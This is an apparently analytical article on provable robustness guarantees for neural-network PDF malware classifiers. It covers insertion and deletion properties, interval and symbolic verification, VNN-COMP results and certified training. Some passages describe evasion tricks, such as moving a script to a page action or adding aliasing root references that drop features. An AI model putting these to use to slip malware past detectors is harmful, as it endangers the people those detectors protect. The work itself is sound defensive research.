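| B | 42 | 288,414 | 143,472 |
| C | one for each pair of root subtrees present | 62,445 | 33,711 |
| D | 42 | 288,414 | 143,472 |
| E | 1 | 6,867 | 3,416 |

B needs 42 boxes, one for every root key, whether or not the file already uses it. D also needs 42, one for each subtree that the attacker might leave alone. The number for A depends on the file, because an attacker can only delete subtrees that the file contains. It averages 4.5 in the training set, so a typical malicious file in this collection uses only four or five of the 42 root keys. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of single subtrees, and C averages 9.1 boxes per file.

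B and D are at opposite ends of the range, and the distances between them need far more boxes. Inserting within $k$ of 42 subtrees takes

$$\binom{42}{k} = \frac{42!}{k!\,(42-k)!}$$

boxes per file. At $k = 2$ this is 861, or about 5.9 million for the training set. At $k = 21$ it is about $5.4 \times 10^{11}$ for a single file. Chen and colleagues report an average of 0.036 seconds to train on a batch of 50 boxes. At that speed one pass over the training boxes would take a little over an hour for $k = 2$ and roughly 84,000 years for $k = 21$.

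There is a cheaper way to prove the intermediate distances. Each region lies inside the next larger one, so

$$R_B(x) \subseteq R_D(x) \subseteq R_E(x) \quad\text{and}\quad R_A(x) \subseteq R_C(x).$$

One successful check of E's box therefore proves every insertion property for that file. If the check fails, the file may still be robust at a smaller distance, but the analyst has to check the separate boxes, and there are 850,668 of them even at $k = 5$.

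The nesting also lets us check published results, and some are inconsistent with it. For a network trained on property E, Chen and colleagues report a VRA of 99.21% for E but only 91.86% for B. A proof for E is also a proof for B, so at least 99.21% of the files have property B. B's figure may be lower because B needs 42 successful proofs per file, while E needs one, and the verifier's approximations can make any of them fail. The table could also contain a mistake, since the same 91.86% appears for B in another model's row. The network trained on D has a similar gap, with 92.21% for B and 99.91% for both D and E.

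### Broken and harmless files inside the region

The boxes contain many files that aren't working malware. Chen and colleagues give the example of inserting /Root/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS without the matching /S entry, which leaves a script that doesn't run. Deletion boxes also contain harmless files, such as the example file with its exploit removed.

Other members of the region don't correspond to any file. In the /Metadata example with two children, the deletion box has $2^3 = 8$ feature lists. Only five are possible: the original, the three that lose one or both children, and the one that loses everything. The other three contain a child without its parent. The verifier also lets each feature that can change take any value between 0 and 1, so the region includes lists with a value such as 0.5 for a path, which no file can have.

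These extra points can make a proof fail but cannot invalidate a successful one. Chen and colleagues allow the region to include benign files as long as the false positive rate doesn't rise.

This condition depends on which files the malware resembles. If a benign file $b$ lies in the region around a malicious file $x$, no classifier can both have the property at $x$ and label $b$ correctly. For property E, $b$ lies in the region when it contains every listed path that $x$ contains. For property A, $b$ lies in the region when someone makes $x$ by adding an exploit under a new root key of an ordinary report $b$, because deleting that key restores the report's features.

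Such collisions are probably rare in the files that Chen and colleagues used. Their malware comes from Contagio, a public collection of web exploits and email attachments, and has few root subtrees. Šrndić and Laskov likewise found that malicious files seldom contain metadata, which they attributed to attackers wanting small files. But a collection with many exploits hidden in real reports would make property A much harder to satisfy without false alarms.

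### Insertion and deletion do not add up to replacement

Chen and colleagues do not define a property for replacement because many replacements "can be viewed as a combination of insertions and deletions". This describes the edit correctly, but the guarantees don't combine in the same way. A and B both start from the original file, so neither covers an insertion into a file from which the attacker has already deleted something.

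The eight-feature example is enough for a counterexample. Take a classifier that calls a file benign if it has /OpenAction/D and lacks /OpenAction/JS, and malicious otherwise. In words, a file is fine if it opens at a certain page and doesn't start a script there. The relevant parts of the list are:

| Edit to the example file | /OpenAction/JS | /OpenAction/D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | malicious |
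| Delete the script | 0 | 0 | malicious |
| Insert the page jump | 1 | 1 | malicious |
| Replace the script with the page jump | 0 | 1 | benign |

Deletions never add /OpenAction/D, and insertions never remove /OpenAction/JS. This classifier therefore has all five properties at the example file, but one replacement within a single root subtree changes its output.

An attacker can make this replacement and keep the exploit by starting it from somewhere else, so "benign" is not always the right answer. Chen and colleagues list four places in their malware from which an exploit can start, including /Root/OpenAction/JS and /Root/Pages/Kids/AA, an entry for actions attached to a page. If the attacker moves the script to the page and puts a page jump in its old place, the file can still attack, but the classifier above calls it benign.

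Even a plain move, with no page jump, is a deletion in one root subtree and an insertion in another, so it falls outside all five regions. Chen and colleagues write that moving the exploit does not work against their model trained on A and B, because the two properties cover it, but the properties they proved do not cover moves. Moves may well fail against that network in practice, since training on both kinds of edit could easily make it harder to fool with a mixture of the two.

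A guarantee for insertions within one subtree doesn't extend to insertions within several subtrees either, and there is experimental evidence for this. The same model has a VRA of 91.86% for B, and a gradient attack that inserted within one subtree fooled it on 0.03% of the test files. When the attack could insert within 41 subtrees, it succeeded on every file.

Two guarantees combine only if the second holds at every file the first edit can produce. A monotone classifier meets this condition for insertions, because no insertion can lower the malicious score of any file. If such a classifier also has property A at $x$, it classifies every file produced by a deletion from $x$ as malicious, and any later insertion leaves that classification unchanged. This argument needs a global insertion guarantee and fails with two local guarantees, as the table shows.

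The same mistake can occur whenever a system checks two kinds of change separately. *CAGE* (2026) concerns software agents that act on data returned by other programs. This data may contain a discrete part, such as a category, and a numerical part. One certificate covers changes to the numerical part alone, and another covers changes to the discrete part alone. *CAGE* states as a theorem that passing both does not guarantee safety when both parts change together.

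The remedy is to put both kinds of edit into one region. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) gives such a region for inputs made of zeros and ones. The attacker may turn up to $\epsilon^+$ zeros into ones and, at the same time, up to $\epsilon^-$ ones into zeros:

$$\{x' : \#\{i : x_i = 0,\ x'_i = 1\} \le \epsilon^+ \ \text{ and }\ \#\{i : x_i = 1,\ x'_i = 0\} \le \epsilon^-\}.$$

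This region is defined by counting features, which is a poor measure for PDF files, but the same idea works for subtrees. For replacement within one root subtree, every feature in that subtree's range can vary from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. This takes 42 boxes per file, as many as B, and matches the description of distance one in the slides by Chen and colleagues.

Combining a deletion range in one subtree with an insertion range in another covers moves as well. If replacements within one subtree are also counted, each of A's boxes becomes 42, or about 187 per file and 1.3 million for the training set. That is four and a half times as many as B needs, which is feasible. The harder problem is false alarms. If /OpenAction can vary, the region around a malicious report contains the same report with an ordinary page jump, and Šrndić and Laskov list /OpenAction/D among the paths that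 most strongly indicate a benign file.

### When an edit leaves its own subtree

An edit under one root key can also change features outside that key's range, which we could safely ignore until now. This happens because when two references lead to the same object, the tree contains that object's contents only once, at the end of the shorter path.

Chen and colleagues handle this with a deletion program that removes the paths in the subtree and any object that nothing else refers to. An object that something else refers to stays in the file, along with its other paths. In the earlier form-field example, deleting /Root/AcroForm can therefore raise features in the /Pages range from 0 to 1, but the box for deletions under /AcroForm, as the paper describes it, keeps that range fixed. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they widened the box in such cases.

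Insertions can have a stranger effect. What follows is an inference from the description of the extractor by Šrndić and Laskov (2016), and Chen and colleagues report no test of it. In the example file, /OpenAction/JS refers to the stream with the exploit, which has the entries /Filter and /Length. Suppose the attacker adds one entry to the root, /Metadata, that refers to the same stream. The extractor searches level by level, so it now reaches the stream through /Metadata. It keeps /OpenAction/JS as a leaf and doesn't look below it. If all the paths involved are on the feature list, these features change:

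| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| /Metadata | 0 | 1 |
| /Metadata/Filter | 0 | 1 |
| /Metadata/Length | 0 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/JS | 1 | 1 |
| /OpenAction/JS/Filter | 1 | 0 |
| /OpenAction/JS/Length | 1 | 0 |

The attacker has only added something to the file, but two features have dropped to 0. The new list lies outside the boxes for B, D and E, and also outside those for A and C because other features have risen. The exploit should still run in a reader program that ignores the unsuitable metadata.

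The same trick can be used higher up the tree. If two root entries refer to the same object, the extractor expands the one that comes first alphabetically. An attacker could add a root key /AAA that refers to the object holding the list of pages, and the features below /Pages would disappear. If /AAA is not on the feature list, nothing replaces them, so the classifier receives the same input as it would after a deletion. Property A covers that case, but E does not. By adding a reference to every numbered object, an attacker might remove most of the features below the root's direct entries.

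Strictly speaking, the certificates remain valid, because they are about feature lists, and in the tree this edit combines an insertion in one root subtree with a deletion in another. But a defender who reads E as "nothing an attacker adds to this file can make it look benign" assumes more than Chen and colleagues proved.

Following every path to every object would avoid the problem, but references can form loops, which make the number of paths infinite. Šrndić and Laskov chose the shortest path partly for this reason. Rejecting unknown root keys would stop /AAA but not /Metadata, and Šrndić and Laskov note that a full list of permitted names would need a complete, current model of the PDF format. A defender could enlarge the insertion boxes so that any feature below a numbered object could fall to 0 as well. For most files, the larger box would include very sparse documents, and the classifier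 would have to label them all malicious.

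## How is a subtree guarantee proved for a given classifier?

With a property written as boxes, a verifier has to show that one particular trained classifier calls every feature list in each box malicious. Chen and colleagues did this for a neural network with 3,514 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and two outputs, a malicious score and a benign score. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum $t$ through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero:

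$$\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t).$$

The network ends with a softmax, which converts the malicious and benign scores into probabilities. A verifier can leave it out because it never changes which score is larger. Below, "score" means the malicious score minus the benign one, and the network classifies a file as malicious if this difference is above zero.

Without ReLU, the score would be a weighted sum of the features, and we could find its lowest value in a box by setting each feature with a positive weight to its lower bound and each feature with a negative weight to its upper bound. With ReLU, each neuron can be off (output zero) or on, and each combination of on and off neurons has its own weighted sum. With 400 neurons, there are up to $2^{400}$ combinations.

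### Plain intervals and symbolic intervals

The simplest way around this is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, used it as the starting point for a verifier called ReluVal. Suppose a neuron has weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, and its inputs lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Its sum then lies between

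$$L = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i \quad\text{and}\quad U = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i,$$

and its output lies between $\max(0, L)$ and $\max(0, U)$. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the score. If the whole range is above zero, it has proved the property for that box.

This can fail even for a network with two neurons. Let $x$ be the feature for the path /Pages/Kids/Resources in a file that lacks it, so an insertion box lets $x$ range from 0 to 1. The neurons are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x + 1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + 0.5)$, and the network's score is $0.25 + h_1 - h_2$.

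| Quantity | Plain interval | Symbolic interval |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | [0, 1] | $x$ |
| $h_1$ | [1, 2] | $x + 1$ |
| $h_2$ | [0.5, 1.5] | $x + 0.5$ |
| Score | [−0.25, 1.75] | 0.75 |

The plain interval for the score includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the guarantee. Its lower end, $0.25 + 1 - 1.5$, combines the value of $h_1$ at $x = 0$ with the value of $h_2$ at $x = 1$, but $x$ can't be both 0 and 1 in the same file. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats the two neurons as independent although they share an input, which Wang and colleagues call the dependency problem.

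Symbolic intervals solve the problem by carrying a formula in $x$ through the network instead of a pair of numbers. Both sums, $x + 1$ and $x + 0.5$, are positive everywhere in the box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The $x$'s then cancel in the score, $0.25 + (x + 1) - (x + 0.5) = 0.75$. This is above zero, so the network classifies the file as malicious whether or not the attacker inserts the path.

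In a larger network, each neuron has a lower formula, which is never above its true value, and an upper formula, which is never below it. Where a weight is negative, the next layer's lower formula uses the neuron's upper formula, and its upper formula uses the neuron's lower one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, symbolic intervals removed about 86% of the overestimation that plain intervals produced.

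Computers store numbers to limited precision, and rounding can make a bound wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of an interval from 0.00000001 to 0.00000002, which rounds to exactly zero at seven decimal places. If the next weight is 1,000, the network's true value is positive but the computed range still contains only zero. ReluVal therefore rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which widens the ranges slightly but keeps the proof valid.

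### Neurons whose sign is uncertain

Symbolic intervals are exact as long as the verifier can determine whether each neuron is on or off. When $L$ is negative and $U$ is positive, the neuron is on for some inputs in the box and off for others, and no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then replaces the formulas it cannot keep with numeric bounds, in the worst case the range from 0 to $U$.

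*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduces a successor, Neurify, which keeps a formula even then. If $t$ is the neuron's sum and lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, t \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t - l).$$

The two lines are parallel, and the gap between them is $-lu/(u-l)$, which is always smaller than the gap of $u$ when the verifier uses only numeric bounds. Chen and colleagues use this relaxation for their PDF classifiers.

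The difference appears when the second neuron is uncertain, as it is if the example's score becomes $-0.75 + \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, again with $x$ between 0 and 1. The second neuron's sum then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so both lines have slope $0.5/(0.5+0.5) = 0.5$.

| Method | Second neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 1.25] |
| Symbolic, formula dropped | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 1.25] |
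| Symbolic, two lines | from $0.5x - 0.25$ to $0.5x$ | [0.25, 1] |
| True values | $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | [0.25, 0.75] |

Only the third method proves the property. Its lower bound on the score is $-0.75 + (x+1) - 0.5x = 0.25 + 0.5x$, which is at least 0.25. Its upper bound is too high, but the proof needs only the lower bound.

The slack from each uncertain neuron passes into the next layer, where it makes more sums look uncertain. A box with many free features therefore tends to give loose bounds, and the box for /Root/Pages has up to 1,195 free features. The number of uncertain neurons also depends on the weights, so Chen and colleagues use these bounds when training the network.

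### Every box must pass

The verifier runs this calculation once per box. For the eight-feature file from the previous section, property B (insertions within one root subtree) needs three boxes. Let $x$ be /Pages/Kids/Resources as before, $d$ be /OpenAction/D, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ be /Metadata and /Metadata/Length. All four are 0 in the original file. Let the score be

$$0.25 + \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x+0.5) - 0.5d - 0.2m_1 - 0.2m_2.$$

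| Box | Free features | Plain intervals | Symbolic intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert within /Metadata | $m_1, m_2$ | [0.35, 0.75] | [0.35, 0.75] |
| Insert within /OpenAction | $d$ | [0.25, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.75] |
| Insert within /Pages | $x$ | [−0.25, 1.75] | 0.75 |
| Insert anywhere (property E) | all four | [−1.15, 1.75] | [−0.15, 0.75] |

With symbolic intervals the first three boxes pass, which proves that the file has property B. With plain intervals the /Pages box fails, so property B is unproved even though the other two boxes pass. Neither method proves property E. In this case the property is false, because inserting all four paths gives a score of −0.15, and the network classifies the result as benign.

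The real classifier has 42 boxes per file for property B, and a file is certified only if the bounds succeed on every box. If each box failed 0.2% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of files would have at least one failure. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how bounds that almost always work on a single box can still leave many files without a certificate.

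### Half a path

The fractional values that a box allows can turn a true property into a false one. Take a network with the score

$$\text{ReLU}(2x - 1) + \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x) - 0.25.$$

At $x = 0$ and at $x = 1$ the score is 0.75, so the network classifies the file as malicious with or without the path. At $x = 0.5$ the score is −0.25. In a real file $x$ is always 0 or 1, so the property holds for every file an attacker could make. A sound verifier that works on the whole range from 0 to 1 can never prove the property, however tight its bounds, because the property is false on that range.

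The bounds and the box thus cause separate losses. Tighter bounds reduce the loss from the bounds, but removing the loss from the box requires a method that restricts the feature to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues computed their VRA from symbolic intervals over the continuous boxes, so their figures include both losses.

### Exact methods

Mixed-integer programming can avoid both losses. A solver for such problems minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. To encode an uncertain neuron with sum $t$ between $l$ and $u$, one introduces its output $z$ and a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

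$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge t, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le t - l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $z = t$, and the neuron is on. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $z = 0$, and the neuron is off. The solver then looks for the lowest score in the box. If that score is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver has found a feature list that violates it.

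Each feature can also be a variable that must be 0 or 1. In the example above, the solver would compare only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and find a minimum of 0.75. Requiring each child's variable to be at most its parent's would exclude the lists in which a path appears without its parent. The answer would then be exact for the feature lists that satisfy these constraints, though some of those lists still belong to broken or harmless files.

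The relaxation in Neurify is closely related to this encoding. If the switch $a$ may take fractional values, $z$ is largest where its two upper limits meet, at $a = (t-l)/(u-l)$. There $z$ equals $u(t-l)/(u-l)$, the upper line given earlier. The fast method loses some accuracy because it does not fix each neuron as on or off, as the exact method does, but the exact method's running time can double with every uncertain neuron.

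Branch and bound makes these decisions one at a time. It first computes a quick bound for the whole box and stops if the bound is above zero. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each half, and keeps splitting the halves that fail until every piece passes or it finds a counterexample. A yes/no feature needs only one split, into 0 and 1, and in the example above both halves give 0.75.

ReluVal splits the ranges of the inputs, which worked well for an aircraft collision warning system with only five inputs. Dividing each of $d$ inputs into $N$ parts shrinks the error roughly in proportion to $1/N$, but it creates $N^d$ boxes, so with 1,195 inputs even one split of each is impossible. Neurify instead splits on uncertain neurons, starting with those whose inputs have the most influence on the score. It adds the condition $t \le 0$ in one half and $t > 0$ in the other, and gives both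 halves to a linear solver. If the solver returns a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the network on it to check that it isn't just a result of the relaxation. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier.

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition that runs them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next edition had thirteen tools, and the winner of its regular track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks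 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

α,β-CROWN combines bounds like those in Neurify with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. A much simpler entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds alone, without any splitting. It found 544 proofs. The comparison probably understates what bounds alone can do on ordinary inputs, because the designers of several image problems had left out cases that simple bounds already settle.

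One set of problems, malbeware, comes from malware classification. Its three networks have about 100,000 to 1.5 million weights and about 4,000 inputs, and the time limit is roughly 100 seconds per problem. The PDF classifier of Chen and colleagues is similar in size, with about 744,000 weights and 3,514 inputs. But difficulty also depends on the size of the input boxes. The organisers had no description of the malbeware problems when they wrote their report, and the malbeware boxes may be much smaller than one that frees 1,195 features completely.

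Another set shows that these tools can handle yes/no inputs. It consists of 100 logical formulas, each with 2 to 100 true/false variables, converted into small networks whose inputs range from 0 to 1. Half of each network computes the formula, and the other half gives a positive output if any input is fractional. The verifier must look for an input that satisfies the formula while keeping this second output at zero or below. The same method could exclude fractional paths from a PDF box, but it adds two neurons for every free feature. For /Root/Pages, that would add 2,390 neurons to a network that has only 400.

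Exact verification remains slow even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, including 14% of the checks on one network. The PDF test set has 143,472 boxes for property B, which would take about four and a half years on one machine at 1,000 seconds each. In practice, a verifier would settle most of them with a quick bound and use the slow search only for the rest.

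For the network trained on properties A and B, only 277 of the 3,416 test files have neither a proof of property B nor a successful gradient attack against them. At 42 boxes per file, an exact search would have to check at most 11,634 boxes, which would take about two weeks at 100 seconds per box. The search might still run out of time on many boxes, but it could show how much of the gap between proof and attack comes from loose bounds and fractional paths, and how much from evasions that the attack missed.

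The tools can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. When two tools give conflicting results, the rules accept the claimed proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample, so one set of problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

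### A consistency check on nested properties

Loose bounds can also explain why some published figures conflict with the nesting of the regions. For the network that Chen and colleagues trained on property D, the VRAs of 99.91% for D and 92.21% for B correspond to 3,413 and 3,150 of the 3,416 test files. (The paper's table gives 3,461 files, but no whole number out of 3,461 rounds to 92.21%.) So at least 263 files have a proof for insertions within 41 subtrees but none for insertions within one.

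If the proofs for D are sound, all 3,413 files have property B as well. The gradient attack, with insertions in one subtree, left 3,414 files (99.94%) correctly classified, which sets an upper limit for B. The true figure for B is therefore 3,413 or 3,414 files, and the 92.21% reflects the verifier's limits more than the network's. This is an inference from the published figures, and Chen and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

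A verifier that uses the relaxation in Neurify can succeed on a large box and fail on a smaller one inside it. The relaxation's slope $u/(u-l)$ depends on the box, and the slope for the smaller box may give a looser bound on the network's output. Wang and colleagues prove that with plain intervals, shrinking the input ranges can never widen the output range, so this failure cannot occur.

Two features in different root subtrees are enough to show this. Let the score be

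$$0.55 + \text{ReLU}(t) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(t+1), \qquad t = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1.$$

The sum $t + 1$ is never negative, so the second neuron is always on and the score simplifies to $0.05 + \text{ReLU}(t) - 0.5t$. Its true minimum is 0.05, at $t = 0$. The verifier replaces $\text{ReLU}(t)$ with its lower line.

| Insertion box | Range of $t$ | Slope | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subtrees | [−1, 1] | 1/2 | 0.05 |
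| Only $x_1$'s subtree | [−1, 0.5] | 1/3 | −0.033 |
| Only $x_2$'s subtree | [−1, −0.5] | none (neuron off) | 0.3 |

In the large box, the slope happens to match the other neuron's weight of 0.5, so $t$ cancels and the bound is exact. In the box for $x_1$, the two terms leave $0.05 - t/6$, which is negative at $t = 0.5$. The verifier can therefore prove the larger property but not the smaller one.

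Training probably makes this more common. The network trained on D learned weights that give good bounds on D's boxes, with the slopes those boxes produce, but it was not trained to give good bounds on B's boxes. The same effect could explain a much smaller conflict in the network trained on A, B and E, whose VRA is 88.99% for E and 88.96% for D, a difference of one file. Rerunning the verifier on the 263 files would show whether the slopes are responsible or the table contains a mistake.

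A verifier can avoid the problem by also trying E's single box, which adds one check per file, or by choosing better slopes. For an uncertain neuron, $\alpha t \le \text{ReLU}(t)$ holds for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, so the slope 1/2 from the large box is still valid in the small one and would prove the property there. α,β-CROWN automatically searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound on each box.

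## How is a classifier trained to meet the guarantee, and what does it cost?

A verifier can only confirm robustness that a network already has, and ordinary training gives a PDF classifier very little robustness to insertions. Chen and colleagues first trained their network in the usual way and reached 99.95% accuracy, but they could not prove property B (insertions within one root subtree) for any malicious test file. A gradient attack that stayed within one subtree fooled the network on every file, so loose bounds did not cause the failure. To get certificates, they had to change the training objective.

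### Minimising the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights, written $\theta$, to make a loss small. The loss $L(y, f_\theta(x))$ measures how wrong the output is when the right label is $y$. With two classes and the standard cross-entropy loss, the loss on a malicious file depends only on its score $s$, the malicious score minus the benign one:

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-s}).$$

A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, a score of 0 gives 0.69, and a score of −3 gives 3.05. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss over the training files. Robust optimisation replaces each file's loss with the largest loss anywhere in its robustness region $R(x)$:

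$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(y, f_\theta(x')).$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the attacker's best edit, and the outer minimum picks the weights that minimize that loss. The loss is largest where the score is lowest, so finding the inner maximum is the same problem the verifier solves. Solving it exactly for every file at every training step would take far too long, so practical methods estimate it from below or from above.

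Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss by running an attack on the current network and using the loss at the altered file the attack finds. The estimate is too low if the attack misses the worst file. For images, the usual attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that networks trained this way resist known attacks much better than ordinary networks but may still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

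Verifiably robust training, also known as certified training, estimates the maximum from above. It takes the verifier's lower bound $\underline{s}$ on the score over the whole region and uses $\log(1 + e^{-\underline{s}})$ as the loss. In a talk, Chen (2019), in *Verifiably Robust Machine Learning for Security*, described this as minimising an overestimate of the attack's success rate. For any file,

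$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(y, f_\theta(x')) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}.$$

A small example shows how much the choice between an attack and a bound can matter. Let $m_1$ be the feature for /Metadata and $m_2$ the feature for /Metadata/Length, both 0 in some malicious file, and let the score be $0.5 - m_1 + m_2$. Inserting the whole subtree leaves the score at 0.5, with a loss of 0.47. Inserting /Metadata without its child lowers the score to −0.5, with a loss of 0.97. An attack that only inserts whole subtrees finds a loss of 0.47, the same as for the original file, so the edit does not change the training loss. The bound is 0.97, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

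Training can lower the bound-based loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, for instance by moving uncertain neurons to where they are clearly on or off. The resulting network is easier to verify and harder to attack.

### Combining the losses

Robust loss alone would be a bad objective here. The boxes exist only for malicious files, so a network that called every file malicious would have almost no robust loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add the ordinary loss, with equal weight:

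$$L_{\text{total}} = L(y, f_\theta(x)) + \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(y, f_\theta(x')).$$

Benign files enter only through the ordinary loss, which is the only part that discourages false alarms.

To train one network on several properties, they mix the training data in mini-batches, groups of 50 examples that each produce one update of the weights. The procedure, which their slides call mixed training, looks roughly like this:

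```
repeat for 20 epochs:
    batches = mini-batches of ordinary files (malicious and benign)
            + mini-batches of boxes for each chosen property
    mix the batches at random
    for each batch:
        if it contains ordinary files:
            loss = average of L(y, f(x))
        if it contains boxes:
            s_low = lower bound on the score over each box
            loss  = average of log(1 + exp(-s_low))
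        change the weights to reduce the loss
```

When training on A and B together, one epoch (a single pass through the data) has 319,069 boxes, or about 6,400 mini-batches, but only 264 mini-batches of ordinary files. The equal weights in the formula therefore hold in training only if the loop repeats the ordinary mini-batches often enough to balance the boxes.

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues split the Contagio collection 70/30. The training set has 6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign files, and the test set has 3,448 and 2,698. Their parser failed on 29 of the malicious training files and 32 of the malicious test files, so the certificates concern the remaining 6,867 and 3,416. (The paper sometimes gives the second number as 3,461, which its own percentages rule out.)

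They chose neural networks because certified training methods for them already existed, while adversarial training of a random forest, the model in PDFrate, needs manual adjustment to keep its accuracy. Every network has the 3,514 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons described earlier. They trained each one for 20 epochs on a desktop computer with one graphics card, using Adam, a standard method for updating weights, at a learning rate of 0.01.

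For comparison, they also trained five networks adversarially, without using a gradient attack. The altered training files had one or two entire subtrees deleted for the deletion properties, and one or 41 entire subtrees inserted for the insertion properties. In the table below, "Adv Retrain A+B" is the network trained on both single deletions and single insertions, and "Robust" marks the networks with bound-based training. The last five columns give the VRA for each property in percent, with insertions listed before deletions.

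| Model | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) | Training (minutes) | B: insert in 1 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert anywhere | A: delete in 1 | C: delete in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.95 | 0.07 | under 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.25 | 49.82 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.51 | 87.47 |
| Robust A | 99.84 | 0.33 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.77 | 89.43 |
| Robust B | 99.72 | 0.59 | 102 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 | 46.43 | 1.26 |
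| Robust C | 99.54 | 1.04 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.94 | 99.77 |
| Robust D | 98.96 | 2.30 | 104 | 92.21 | 99.91 | 99.91 | 18.00 | 9.84 |
| Robust E | 99.14 | 1.93 | 6 | 91.86 | 99.21 | 99.21 | 62.68 | 6.12 |
| Robust A+B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 84 | 91.86 | 0 | 0 | 99.68 | 85.28 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 84 | 99.00 | 88.96 | 88.99 | 99.03 | 58.58 |

Training time depends mostly on the number of boxes. Robust E has one box per malicious file and took six minutes, while Robust B and Robust D have 42 per file and took over an hour and a half. All of these times are short by the standards of machine learning.

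### Where bound-based training made a difference

Adversarial training produced no insertion certificates. Adv Retrain A+B had a VRA of 0 on property B, which could in principle reflect loose bounds, since its ERA was 84.6%. The networks trained on one insertion property were more clearly not robust. The attack reduced the ERA of Adv Retrain B to 9.57% on property B and that of Adv Retrain D to 0 on property D, the properties they had been trained for. Both had trained on whole inserted subtrees, while the attack could insert parts of them, as in the /Metadata example. It isn't clear why adding deletions to the training raised the ERA on property B from 9.57% to 84.6%, though the attack's poor search may have inflated the second figure.

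For single deletions, however, adversarial retraining takes less computation than training with verified bounds and gets nearly the same guarantee. Adv Retrain A has a VRA of 99.24% on property A, and Robust A has 99.77%, a difference of 18 files. Adv Retrain A also raises two false alarms on the test set instead of nine. Even the baseline has a VRA of 90.25%, and a certificate is equally valid however the network was trained. At distance two, training with the bounds helps more. Robust C has a VRA of 99.77% on property C, against 88.91% for Adv Retrain C, but false alarms rise from three to 28.

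The experiment also shows that the bounds become tight on the property a network was trained on. For each of the five networks trained on a single property, the VRA on that property is within 0.2 percentage points of the ERA, so the proof and the attack give the same result on nearly every file. The gap is wider on properties the network wasn't trained on. Robust A has a VRA of 89.43% on property C, but the gradient attack fooled it on fewer than 0.5% of the files. Much of the remaining 10% is probably robust but unproven, since Robust A never trained on C's boxes.

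Training on one distance carries over to others of the same kind, but unevenly. Robust A gains on C, and Robust D and E gain on B, but Robust B gains nothing on D or E. Because the regions are nested, training on a large one should help with a small one, but this gives no reason to expect the reverse.

### Insertions against deletions

Robust B is worse than the baseline at deletions. Its VRA on property A fell from 90.25% to 46.43%, and the gradient attack left 50.06% of files correctly classified, so the weakness is real for about half of the files. Robust A has no insertion certificates, and the attack fooled it on every file under property B. Chen and colleagues describe this as a conflict between training for different tasks.

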